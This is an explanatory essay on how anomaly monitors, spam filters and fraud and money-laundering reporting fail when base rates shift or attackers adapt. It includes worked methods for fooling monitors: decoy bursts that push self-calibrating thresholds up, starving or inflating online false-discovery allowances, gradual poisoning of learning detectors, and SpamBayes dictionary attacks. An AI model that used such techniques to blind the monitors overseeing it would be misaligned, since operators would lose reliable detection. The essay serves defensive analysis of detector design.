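The rate detector would protect the invented monitor well against sudden increases in traffic. If it raised an alarm whenever traffic exceeded the usual level by 30%, an attacker who stayed just below that limit could lower β only to 0.077% and the detection rate only to 89%. A looser limit that allowed for quiet nights and busy middays would still be useful, because an attacker at night could make the threshold only about as strict as it normally is at midday.

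However, an alarm about the data rate doesn't identify the attacks that the stricter threshold missed. If the operator responded to nine million extra sessions by restoring the usual threshold, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers could open only 12% of the queue. The operator could store the day's scores and examine the missed events later, but that wouldn't stop an attack in progress. A rate detector that based its baseline on recent weeks of traffic could also fail to flag a slow increase.

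### Monitors that calibrate themselves

Other monitors move the threshold directly in response to their own alarms. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version, closely related to the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each event, the monitor updates its threshold q:

new q = old q + η(e − a).

Here e is 1 if the event raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, a is the target alarm rate, and η, the gain, sets how fast the threshold moves. With a target of 10%, one alarm raises the threshold as much as nine quiet events lower it. As long as the threshold stays within some range, the long-run alarm rate equals the target whatever the scores mean, so an alarm rate that is on target doesn't show that the monitor is catching anything.

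Atarmla then derives how many extra alarms a lasting change can cause. If all scores suddenly rise by δ, the threshold has to rise by δ to catch up, and each alarm above the target rate moves it up by η. The change therefore causes about δ/η extra alarms, however long it lasts. Atarmla calls this number the evidence budget and proves that the estimate is correct to within one alarm. In simulations with a gain of η = 0.05, a rise of two standard deviations produced exactly 40 extra alarms in every run, after which the alarm rate returned to 10%.

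A gradual change spreads its alarms out over time. If scores rise by c per event, the alarm rate settles at a + c/η, as long as c is below η(1 − a). This rate depends on how fast the scores rise, not on how far they have risen. At 0.0005 standard deviations per event, scores would rise by five standard deviations over 10,000 events, but the simulated alarm rate rose only from 10% to 11%. In another run, a sudden rise of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate in a moving window to 26%, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

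Whether an operator notices an alarm rate of 11% depends on how much the rate normally varies. The threshold updates keep it unusually steady, because a run of extra alarms makes further alarms less likely. An operator who treats alarms as independent will therefore overestimate the random variation. In one of Atarmla's tests, the overestimate was about fivefold over 3,200 events. When a drift raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points, a second detector that used the correct variation flagged it in all 40 runs, while one that assumed independence never did.

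Atarmla also proves a limit that better statistics can't remove. Suppose an operator requires a low false-alarm rate under any harmless drift of up to one point a week, up or down. If harmless scores fall by one point a week while a fault adds two points a week, the total rises by one point a week, exactly like a drift the operator has agreed to tolerate. No detector that meets the requirement can reliably catch the fault, however large it eventually becomes. In general, faults that grow at up to twice the tolerated speed can go undetected. This is a worst case, since the harmless scores have to be moving in the opposite direction.

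Choosing the gain involves a similar compromise. With a high gain, the threshold adjusts to faster drifts and the monitor raises fewer alarms after a sudden change, but a low gain leaves the threshold wrong for longer after a legitimate change.

A fixed baseline doesn't guarantee the detection of slow changes either. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted what simulated robots sensed and tested detectors that compared errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. Hong found a sharp boundary in the speed of the drift, below which the detectors almost never reacted and above which they almost always did. They also missed every drift that rose and fell regularly around zero. Atarmla describes the slow failures as an example of self-calibration, but that can't explain them because the baseline was fixed.

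Atarmla's theory fits a slowly failing sensor better than separate attacks among a million sessions, and the paper mentions deliberate exploitation only as a possibility. But the update rule works the same way whoever causes the alarms, so decoys should be able to raise the threshold. Suppose the invented monitor calibrates itself to its normal alarm rate of 0.109%, with a gain of 0.001 standard deviations. A quick burst of 3,000 conspicuous decoys would raise the threshold by about three standard deviations, reducing the detection rate from 90% to about 4%. Even with no further alarms, the threshold would take nearly three days to fall back. Reviewers would see a burst of decoys and then an unusually quiet queue. Capping how far the threshold can move in a day would limit the damage but cause more false alarms after real changes in traffic.

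Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied attackers directly. Their detector represents each event as a point, keeps a running average of recent points, and raises an alarm on any event more than a fixed distance from that average. It learns only from events it accepts. An attacker can therefore send acceptable events that gradually pull the average towards a planned attack. If the attacker controls all the traffic, the average moves in proportion to the number of events sent. If the attacker supplies only a share s of it, ordinary events keep pulling the average back, and the expected shift can never exceed

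s / (1 − s)

times the alarm distance. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the average by about a twentieth of that distance, and moving it by the full distance takes half of the traffic. On the invented monitor, even 10,000 attacks a day are only 1% of sessions and could move such an average by only 1%.

This is encouraging for a monitor that uses one model for everyone, but a monitor with a separate model for each customer or machine is more vulnerable, because one attacker may supply most of the data for one of those models.

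The bound also requires the detector to keep accepting ordinary events. As the average moves, some of these events fall outside the detector's limit and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores an earlier model and pauses learning when the false-positive rate gets too high. With that rate limited to 1%, the attacker with 5% of the traffic could move the average by only 6%. The safeguard needs a reliable measure of false positives, though, and an attacker who can cause them might trigger the pause to keep the model out of date.

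*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) demonstrates gradual poisoning on a detector that kept learning to predict a smooth wave. The researchers trained it on a series of waves between the normal one and a distorted one, until the distorted wave no longer raised an alarm. This demonstration used a single artificial signal, and the paper's overall argument is that such detectors are robust.

### Estimating the base rate from alarms

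An operator who uses the expected-cost or target-precision rule needs a current estimate of the base rate. The monitor's own alarms seem to offer one. If A is the share of all events that raise an alarm, then

A = pD + (1 − p)F.

Solving for the base rate gives

p = (A − F) / (D − F).

On a normal day, the invented monitor raises 1,090 alarms on 1,000,100 sessions, and the formula correctly gives 100 attacks. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, because most alarms are false. The table shows what an operator would calculate in several situations, assuming a 90% detection rate in each.

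| Attacks per day | True detection rate | False-positive rate the operator assumes (true rate 0.1%) | Alarms | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 100 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.09% | 1,090 | 211 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.11% | 1,090 | −11 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 99 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 10 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured false-alarm rate is enough to double the estimate or make it negative. Ordinary sampling error can be that large even if an operator checks 100,000 sessions known to be benign, which would produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. Reducing the error to a tenth of that would require ten million benign sessions.

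The daily alarm count also varies by chance, so even if both rates are known exactly, an estimate from one day's alarms has a standard error of about 35 attacks. Such an estimate can reveal a flood of attacks, but it can't distinguish a day with no attacks from one with 20. Averaging over many days reduces this error but not the error caused by a wrong false-positive rate.

Evasion causes a more serious problem, because a low number of alarms doesn't show that there are few attacks. The number of true alarms depends on the product of the attack rate and the detection rate, so a thousand attacks detected 9% of the time produce the same 90 true alarms as a hundred detected 90% of the time. The operator needs separate evidence, such as planted tests or reports from victims.

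In the last row, the attackers have sent the usual 100 attacks but disguised them, so the estimate falls to 10. Under the expected-cost rule, with a miss counted as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator would then raise the required likelihood ratio from 20 to about 200. Successful evasion would therefore make the next evasion easier. Operators can avoid this by setting the threshold for the worst base rate that attackers might choose.

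Machine learning researchers use the same calculation for any number of classes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. Some months later, it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The researchers measure how often the program gives each answer for each true condition, arrange these rates in a table called a confusion matrix, and invert the matrix to estimate how common each condition has become. They then use the estimate to correct the program's predictions, without needing labels for the new patients. With two classes, inverting the matrix gives the formula above. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that the inversion can amplify small errors in the matrix, as in the example with 0.09% and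 0.1%.

Another common method converts each score into a probability of attack using an assumed base rate, takes the average of those probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes both methods as the state of the art for correcting an already trained classifier. It adds that the repeated-averaging method assumes the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate on the new data, an assumption later papers rarely mention.

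Like Elkan's conversion formula, label-shift correction assumes that each class still looks the same. Attackers can break that assumption by disguising their attacks or by introducing a kind missing from the training data. Lipton and colleagues also offer a test for label shift, which checks whether the distribution of the program's answers has changed. The test would miss the thousand disguised attacks, because the monitor would still raise 1,090 alarms.

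Other guarantees fail for the same reason. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) considers detectors that return a set of possible labels and use clean data to ensure that the set contains the correct label with, for example, 95% probability. If attackers change their traffic's scores, the actual probability can be arbitrarily low.

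An operator can check part of the assumption by comparing the distribution of recent scores with earlier ones. If only the base rate has changed, some mixture of the old benign scores and the old attack scores should reproduce the new distribution. A poor fit would suggest that attacks or benign sessions look different from before. But attacks that closely resemble benign sessions, which are the most likely to get past the monitor, would hardly affect the fit.

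### Earning permission for later alarms

A monitor can also aim for a target precision without estimating the base rate. Statisticians call an alarm a discovery, and they call the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate. Online methods decide on each event as it arrives. They limit the false discovery rate by keeping an allowance for raising alarms, which shrinks as they check events and grows when they raise an alarm. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains how these methods work.

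The monitor again raises an alarm when an event's p-value is below the current threshold. That threshold is also the highest probability that a benign event would raise an alarm at that moment. Adding up all the thresholds so far therefore gives a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms. The monitor chooses its thresholds so that

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of alarms so far) ≤ target.

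With a target of 50%, each alarm normally allows the sum to grow by another 0.5. Testing an event uses some of this allowance, which the literature calls alpha-wealth. This doesn't require checking whether an alarm was real. But the guarantee requires valid p-values, and its simplest form assumes they are independent.

Ramdas and colleagues describe two problems with this arrangement. The first, which they call piggybacking, occurs when many early discoveries build up so much allowance that the monitor uses lenient thresholds later. If real discoveries then become scarce, the monitor can raise a string of false alarms while the average over its whole history stays within the target. The second, alpha-death, occurs when a long quiet period uses up nearly all of the allowance, leaving the threshold so strict that the monitor may never make another discovery. *Online FDR Controlling procedures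 for statistical SIS Model* (2026) still lists both as well-documented problems of these methods.

This literature treats piggybacking and alpha-death as statistical defects, and the idea that attackers could cause them on purpose is an inference. Decoys should cause piggybacking because the rule counts each one as a discovery. A 50% target allows one false alarm for every real discovery, so 11,000 decoys could let the invented monitor raise as many as 11,000 false alarms later, which reviewers would have to handle after the decoys had stopped.

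The closest evidence concerns methods that examine a complete batch of results at once. The best known, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which the p-value is no more than i × target/N. It counts everything up to that position as a discovery, so each extra small p-value relaxes the limit for the others. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) showed that an attacker who alters a few results, sometimes just one, can push the false discovery rate well above its target. The effect is small when the procedure would make many discoveries without the attack. In simulations for *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), attackers who didn't know which results were truly null did almost as much damage as attackers who did. These attackers altered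 scores and didn't wait for an allowance to run out, so the results support the worry about decoys but provide no evidence about starving.

Starving should work too, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the invented monitor raises 100 alarms and then none. Under a standard schedule from Ramdas and colleagues for spending the allowance, and with the same bell curves as before, the permission earned from those alarms would let the monitor detect about 37% of attacks a day after the last alarm and 21% after ten days. A monitor with a longer history of alarms would lose sensitivity more slowly.

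Ramdas and colleagues propose giving recent alarms more weight than old ones and letting an exhausted monitor stop testing for a while before it starts afresh. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that a monitor that has stopped testing will miss even the most critical events. They keep the fading memory but add a minimum threshold, which applies however long ago the last alarm was:

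minimum threshold = target × η × (1 − δ).

Here δ is the weight that an alarm keeps after each new event, and η is a small smoothing constant, unrelated to Atarmla's gain. In simulations with 20,000 events each, standard methods detected almost no anomalies once anomalies became rare. Their measured precision still looked excellent because they raised hardly any alarms. The new method still detected a substantial share of anomalies, but its precision fell.

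A longer memory reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more attacks after a long lull. The simulations used a δ of 0.99, which gives a memory of about 100 events. On the invented monitor, with a target of 50% and η set to 1, that would give a minimum threshold of 0.5% and about 5,000 false alarms a day. A memory of about a million sessions would allow only one false alarm every two days, but the monitor would detect only about 30% of attacks when attackers returned from a long absence. Alarms from the detected attacks would then start to relax the threshold again.

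Rebjock and colleagues found that their method offered about the same trade-off between detection and precision as a fixed threshold. Its advantage is that operators can choose a target precision in advance, without labelled attacks. If attackers can control how many alarms the monitor raises, they can also influence the threshold, and operators have to weigh that risk against the convenience.

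## Spam and fraud filters that learn from what attackers send

Adjusting a threshold changes how high an event's suspicion score must be to raise an alarm, but not how the monitor computes that score. Operators of spam and fraud filters also change the scoring, by regularly retraining the filters on recent messages and payments. Attackers have sent a large part of that data for decades, and they decide how much to send and what it looks like.

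### How much the share of spam varies

Attacks make up 1 in 10,000 of the invented monitor's sessions, whereas spam often makes up most of a person's mail. If 85% of messages were spam, a filter with the invented monitor's detection and false-positive rates would have a precision above 99.9%. Low precision is therefore rarely a problem for spam filters, and their designers worry more about how many legitimate messages the filters block, because people seldom look in the spam folder.

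The share of spam still matters when researchers compare filters. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, noted that spam made up 16.6% to 88.2% of the messages in research collections. In one person's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. A second estimate, a weekly share of 67% to 99%, is less reliable because it combines one archive's spam with another person's legitimate mail.

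A filter that wins a comparison at one share can lose it at another. Suppose filter A misses 10% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses only 2% of spam but blocks 2% of legitimate mail. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message, the costs per 100 messages, in units of one missed spam, are:

| Share of spam | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
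| 32% | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 3.8 |

Fawcett made the same point with a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of spam, p, with the two costs:

p × cost of missed spam / [p × cost of missed spam + (1 − p) × cost of blocked mail].

With the same ten-to-one cost ratio, the month's variation in that one mailbox moves this number from 0.04 to 0.47, nearly half its possible range. A test set with a fixed share of spam covers only one point in that range.

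The content of spam changes as well. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men so heavily that the *New York Times* covered the campaign. Soon afterwards, few of the words specific to it were still useful for recognising spam. Elkan's formula doesn't help with such changes because it corrects only for a new base rate. Fawcett suggested estimating the current share of spam from an average that favours recent days, but left the best method open.

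### The disconnection of McColo

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm. Its customers included the controllers of several large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The computers stopped sending spam once they lost contact with their controllers.

The security company IronPort saw spam fall by more than 40%, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008). Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, recorded about 60% fewer delivery attempts. The blog garwarner (2008) cites a filtering company where spam dropped from 85% to 71.9% of all mail within three hours.

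With that change in share, the number of spam messages per legitimate message fell by 55%, from 5.7 to 2.6. A filter that still assumed a share of 85% would have overestimated the odds of spam by a factor of 2.2, so it would have treated a message with an even chance of being spam as 69% likely to be spam.

Other reports put the fall in spam between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed some of it. The base rate an operator measures therefore depends on where in a chain of filters it counts spam.

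Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the incoming mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so the change in volume after McColo was disconnected came from the spammers. The provider's simplest defences had the largest drop in messages blocked. Rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses, which the provider did for some customers, had stopped up to 900,000 messages a day before the disconnection but stopped only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blacklists of known senders also caught a smaller proportion of the remaining spam.

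The defences caught a smaller share of spam because most of the botnet spam, which they caught best, had disappeared, not because anyone had found a way around them. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported that spam began to increase after two weeks and was back at its old level after four months. An operator who judged a blacklist only by the share of spam it caught might have stopped using it just before it became useful again.

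### Spam that teaches a filter to block legitimate mail

Spammers can also send messages to change what a filter learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that had more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on past mail. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score is

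share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

It then combines the scores of a message's most informative words and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

The formula compares shares within each class, so a hundredfold increase in ordinary spam would barely change the scores. But spammers can change them by choosing which words to put in their spam. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. The surname's score is 0, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If 101 new spam messages contain the surname, its score rises to 0.83. If the same messages also contain a common word that had appeared in 200 legitimate messages and five spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.02 to 0.34. The attack raises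 the scores of rare words the most, and these are often the words that identify a person's own mail.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, such as weekly, and correctly labels the attack messages as spam. The attackers could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers. The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on email from the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the filter learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attack messages contained a large part of the English vocabulary.

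When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, counting those it labelled unsure. Nelson and colleagues expected most users to stop using such a filter, which would let all the spam through, but they did not test this with real users. At 2% of the training messages, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack.

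In a more selective version, attackers try to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They guess some of the words it will contain and send spam that includes them. In tests with 20 target messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. The filter would otherwise work normally, so the victim would have little reason to suspect an attack.

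The first defence measures the effect of each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. Each broad attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every broad attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against the selective attack because its damage appears only when the target message arrives.

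The second defence recalculates the filter's thresholds after each retraining. The idea is that an attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but even when attack messages were only 1% of the training mail, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, which users would have had to sort themselves.

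Large providers would find it hard to test every message this way. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day, with a success rate of more than 99.9%. Even at that rate, up to 14 million unwanted messages could get through every day. Gmail also blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to Ramírez's *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (2026).

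Gmail's volume gives Google some protection, since an attacker would have to send more than 140 million messages a day to account for 1% of its spam. A filter trained on a single organisation's mail is much easier to influence, as are the parts of a large filter that adapt to one user. User reports are another possible way to influence a filter. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Attackers with many accounts could file false reports, so an operator who trains on reports needs to judge how much to trust each account that files them.

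### Fraud labels that arrive late and selectively

Spam filters get many labels quickly because users see their mail. A bank usually learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if an investigator checks it or the cardholder complains. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, investigators call only the holders of the most suspicious cards because calls take time, and they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. Other labels can take about a month to arrive because they depend on when cardholders read their statements and how long the bank takes to process a dispute. The system eventually counts undisputed payments as genuine.

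Each source of labels biases retraining differently. The investigators' labels are recent but come only from payments that the current model flags as suspicious. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, investigators never see it, so they add no examples of it to the next model's training data. The delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date. If fraudsters changed their methods every three weeks, they would abandon each method before the model could be retrained on disputes that arrive a month after the payment.

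Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways to use both kinds of labels on about 77 million online payments by European cardholders, roughly 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the remaining labels arrived after a week. The table gives results for the larger data set, 54.8 million payments from August 2014 to May 2015.

| Training data | Share of checked cards with fraud | Chance that a random fraud scores above a random genuine payment |
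|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 87% |
| Delayed labels only | 25% | 94% |
| Both, pooled in one model | 25% | 91% |
| Both, in separate models whose scores are averaged | 37% | 94% |
| Every payment from the past week, correctly labelled (impossible in practice) | 30% | 96% |

Training one model on both the investigators' labels and the delayed labels worked no better than using the delayed labels alone, because the delayed set was so much larger that the investigators' labels had little influence. Training a separate model on each set gave the investigators' labels more influence. A model trained only on the investigators' labels did well on the payments it ranked most suspicious but was the worst at ranking payments overall, so it would be poor at finding a new fraud that doesn't yet look suspicious.

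A standard correction for selective data gives more weight to the kinds of payment that were unlikely to be selected. It made results worse here, lowering the share of checked cards with fraud from 32% to 26%. Selection and fraud were closely linked, so the correction reduced the influence of the payments that looked most like fraud. The same correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, a rule that didn't depend directly on whether a payment was fraudulent.

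The number of frauds also affected the filters' measured performance. Their precision peaked in February 2015, when the most cards were affected, and was low in October 2014, when the fewest were. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore suggest dividing precision by the highest value possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, precision is 40%. If 50 cards had fraud that day, the highest possible precision was 50%, so the adjusted figure is 80%. This separates the filter's performance from the fraudsters' activity, but the bank can't calculate it until the late labels arrive, and frauds that nobody reports still distort it.

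### Card testing and quiet accounts

Fraudsters with many stolen card numbers often don't know which cards still work. They find out by making bursts of small payments, known as card testing, and then use or sell the working cards. These bursts suddenly raise the base rate of fraud, but each payment is easy to overlook.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that banks often assume the cost of missing a fraud is proportional to the payment. On that assumption, missing a €1 test costs €1, even if it leads to a €1,000 theft the next day. A better estimate would include the later losses that stopping the card could prevent. Small charges are also easy for cardholders to miss. If half of 2,000 tests went undisputed, the bank would add 1,000 frauds to its training data as genuine payments. On a day with 100 other known frauds, the 1,000 disputed tests would make up 91% of the fraud labels. A model trained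 mainly on that day's data could become good at recognising tests and worse at recognising the thefts that follow.

A burst is easier to see at the shop where it happens. If 2,000 tests are among a million payments across a bank, they are 0.2% of the total, but at a small online shop with 200 ordinary orders a day, they would be 91% of the day's payments. Counting payments and refusals per shop can therefore reveal a burst that checking each payment separately would miss. Fraudsters can spread their tests across many shops, but then they need to find more shops that accept them.

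Other fraudsters open an account, behave like good customers for months, and then spend up to the credit limit with no intention of paying. Lenders call this bust-out fraud. All the early payments are genuine, so their labels are correct, but they lead the bank to treat the account as safe. Many fraud systems compare a payment with the customer's usual spending. If such a system raised an alarm at five times the average payment, a fraudster who increased the account's average from €50 to €200 would move the alarm threshold from €250 to €1,000.

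Waiting costs the fraudster money, because they have to keep paying bills on every account. The lender may also record the final loss as an unpaid debt, in which case the fraud model never receives a fraud label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues didn't study card testing or quiet accounts separately, so we can only infer how much either one harms retraining.

### Over-reporting without an attacker

Reports of suspicious activity can lose their value even if nobody tries to overload the people who read them. Banks must report suspected money laundering to the government and can be fined if they don't. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how those fines affect reporting. Takáts uses "crying wolf" to mean reporting too much, not the reaction to false alarms described earlier as the cry-wolf effect.

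In the model, a bank handles one payment, which is money laundering with probability p. The bank can pay to check the payment and receives a high or low signal that is correct with probability s. It then decides whether to file a report. Filing costs c. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report. There is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

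After a low signal, the probability of laundering is

b = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s].

If the government uncovers unreported laundering with probability i, and the fine is f, staying silent has an expected cost of b × i × f. The bank will therefore report even low-signal payments once

f > c / (b × i).

Above this limit, the bank reports everything, so the government learns nothing from a report. The chance of prosecuting a launderer falls to what it would be if the bank didn't check payments at all. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for checks and reports. Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank saves money by not checking, so prosecutions are highest when fines are between these two levels.

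Suppose 1% of payments are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 0.5% of unreported laundering. The bank starts to report everything when the fine exceeds about $18 million. If laundering doubles to 2% of payments, low-signal payments become about twice as risky, and in Takáts's model the government would also investigate them about twice as hard. That threshold then falls to about $4.4 million, so a $10 million fine that used to produce useful reports would now make them worthless. A higher base rate can therefore trigger over-reporting even if the fine doesn't change. The launderers don't need to intend this, and in the model they make no decisions.

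Takáts found American data that fit the model. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, increased its fines for reporting failures from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew more than twice as fast per year after 2000 as before, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are only national trends, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

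By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The two findings can both be right, because stronger pressure improves reporting in Takáts's model until fines pass the limit, and fines in Italy may not have passed it. Excessive reporting remains a central concern for researchers who study the design of these rules, including dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022).

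American reports have kept increasing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, compared with 4.3 million in 2022. Penalties in fiscal 2025 came to more than $1.3 billion. The number of reports grew about 12% in three years, much more slowly than Takáts described, and the totals don't show whether the additional reports were useful.

FinCEN presents the reports as valuable, partly because in 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators, the main subject appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business. The reports counted include routine reports of large cash payments as well as suspicious activity reports. This figure is closer to a detection rate than to precision, and it would reach 100% if banks reported every customer. The share of investigations that began with a report is a more demanding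 measure, and it was 11.7%.

FinCEN doesn't publish the share of suspicious activity reports that prove useful, but its figures show that about 20,000 of the year's reports, or about 0.4%, named someone the FBI was investigating across five programmes. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because hundreds of other agencies can search them and some reports will matter only in later cases.

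Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report to discourage unnecessary ones. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without removing this incentive. A fee would also discourage some reports that are weak but correct, so it would have to be small enough that banks still reported truly suspicious customers. Letting banks state how strongly they suspect each customer would address the problem more directly, because investigators could then rank the reports. But banks that faced fines only for missed cases would still have a reason to overstate their suspicions.

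## Setting a threshold against an opponent who picks the attack rate

The launderers in Takáts's model don't respond to incentives, although the banks do. The expected-cost rule has a similar gap, because it treats the base rate as fixed and finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost at that rate. Attackers can see how an operator responds to alarms and then attack more or less often, whereas a disease doesn't become more common because a hospital changes its test. An operator can look for a threshold that works tolerably at any attack rate, or try to predict the rate from what attackers stand to gain and lose.

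### A threshold with the same cost at every attack rate

At a fixed threshold, the graph of the expected cost per session, (1 − p)F + pC(1 − D), against the base rate p is a straight line. As before, C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The line starts at F, the cost when no session is an attack, and ends at C(1 − D), the cost when every session is one. If the line slopes upwards, attackers do the most damage by attacking as often as they can. If it slopes downwards, the average cost is highest when nobody attacks, because false alarms then cost more than misses would. The operator can make the line flat by choosing the threshold at which

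C(1 − D) = F.

At this threshold, the miss rate times the loss from a miss equals the false-positive rate times the loss from a false alarm, so the attack rate doesn't affect the average loss. A lower threshold would raise the false-positive rate and a higher one would raise the miss rate, so either would increase the worst-case average loss.

*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes the geometry behind this rule. If an operator always knew the base rate and adjusted the threshold to it, the graph of cost against base rate would be an arch, low when almost every session is benign or almost every session is an attack, and highest somewhere in between. The cost of each fixed threshold is a straight line that touches the arch at the base rate the threshold suits best. The flat line touches the arch at its peak, so the threshold that guards against every attack rate is the one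 best suited to the rate with the highest cost.

### The watchdog that sometimes ignores its detector

Cárdenas and colleagues apply the rule to wireless networks in which devices forward one another's messages. A selfish device may let others forward its messages but drop the ones it should forward. Neighbouring devices act as watchdogs and listen for the device to forward each message. They can fail to hear a message that it did forward, for example because another transmission drowned it out, and they can also fail to notice a dropped one. In their example, the detector has a false-positive rate of 50% and a detection rate of 75%.

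The network's operator is running a trial to decide whether to keep the watchdogs. The selfish devices try to make the watchdogs look unreliable by dropping messages at the rate that causes the most errors. False accusations and misses count equally. The table shows how often a watchdog is wrong under three rules.

| Watchdog's rule | No messages dropped | Two in five dropped | All dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
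| Always follow the detector | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Never accuse anyone | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Follow the detector four times in five, otherwise accuse nobody | 40% | 40% | 40% |

To find the third rule, let q be the fraction of the time the watchdog follows its detector. Its false-positive rate is then 0.5q and its miss rate is 1 − 0.75q. These are equal when q = 1/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.8, so the watchdog ignores the detector one time in five. The error probability is then 0.4 at any attack rate.

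The selfish devices do best by dropping two messages in five. If they dropped fewer, a watchdog that knew the rate could get below 40% by never accusing anyone, and if they dropped more, it could do so by always following the detector.

The watchdog needs to randomise because its detector has only one setting, at which false accusations are twice as likely as misses. A monitor with a finely graded score can usually reach the equal-loss point by moving its threshold instead. In both cases, the guarantee covers changes in how often attackers attack, but not new ways of dropping messages that the detector is less likely to notice.

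### Why guarding against every rate is usually too cautious

Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can leave a detector at a poor setting if the worst case never happens. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally harmful, and a monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 2% at the worst-case setting. On the invented monitor's traffic, it would raise 20,000 false alarms a day, nearly 17 times as many as the reviewers can investigate.

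The result is even more extreme when misses cost more. Suppose a miss again costs 500 times as much as a false alarm and the invented monitor's scores follow the same bell curves. The equal-cost threshold then catches 99.97% of attacks but also flags 16.6% of harmless sessions. On a normal day, it would cost the operator about 166,000 units, more than three times the 50,000 lost with no monitor. It would be the best threshold only if attackers sent about 410,000 attacks a day, or 29% of all sessions.

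An operator can avoid this by guarding only against a plausible range of attack rates. The next table compares thresholds designed for three ranges. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Designed for | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Cost at 100 attacks a day | Cost at 1,000 | Cost at 410,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks a day | 0.20% | 93.3% | 5,400 | 35,400 | 13.7 million |
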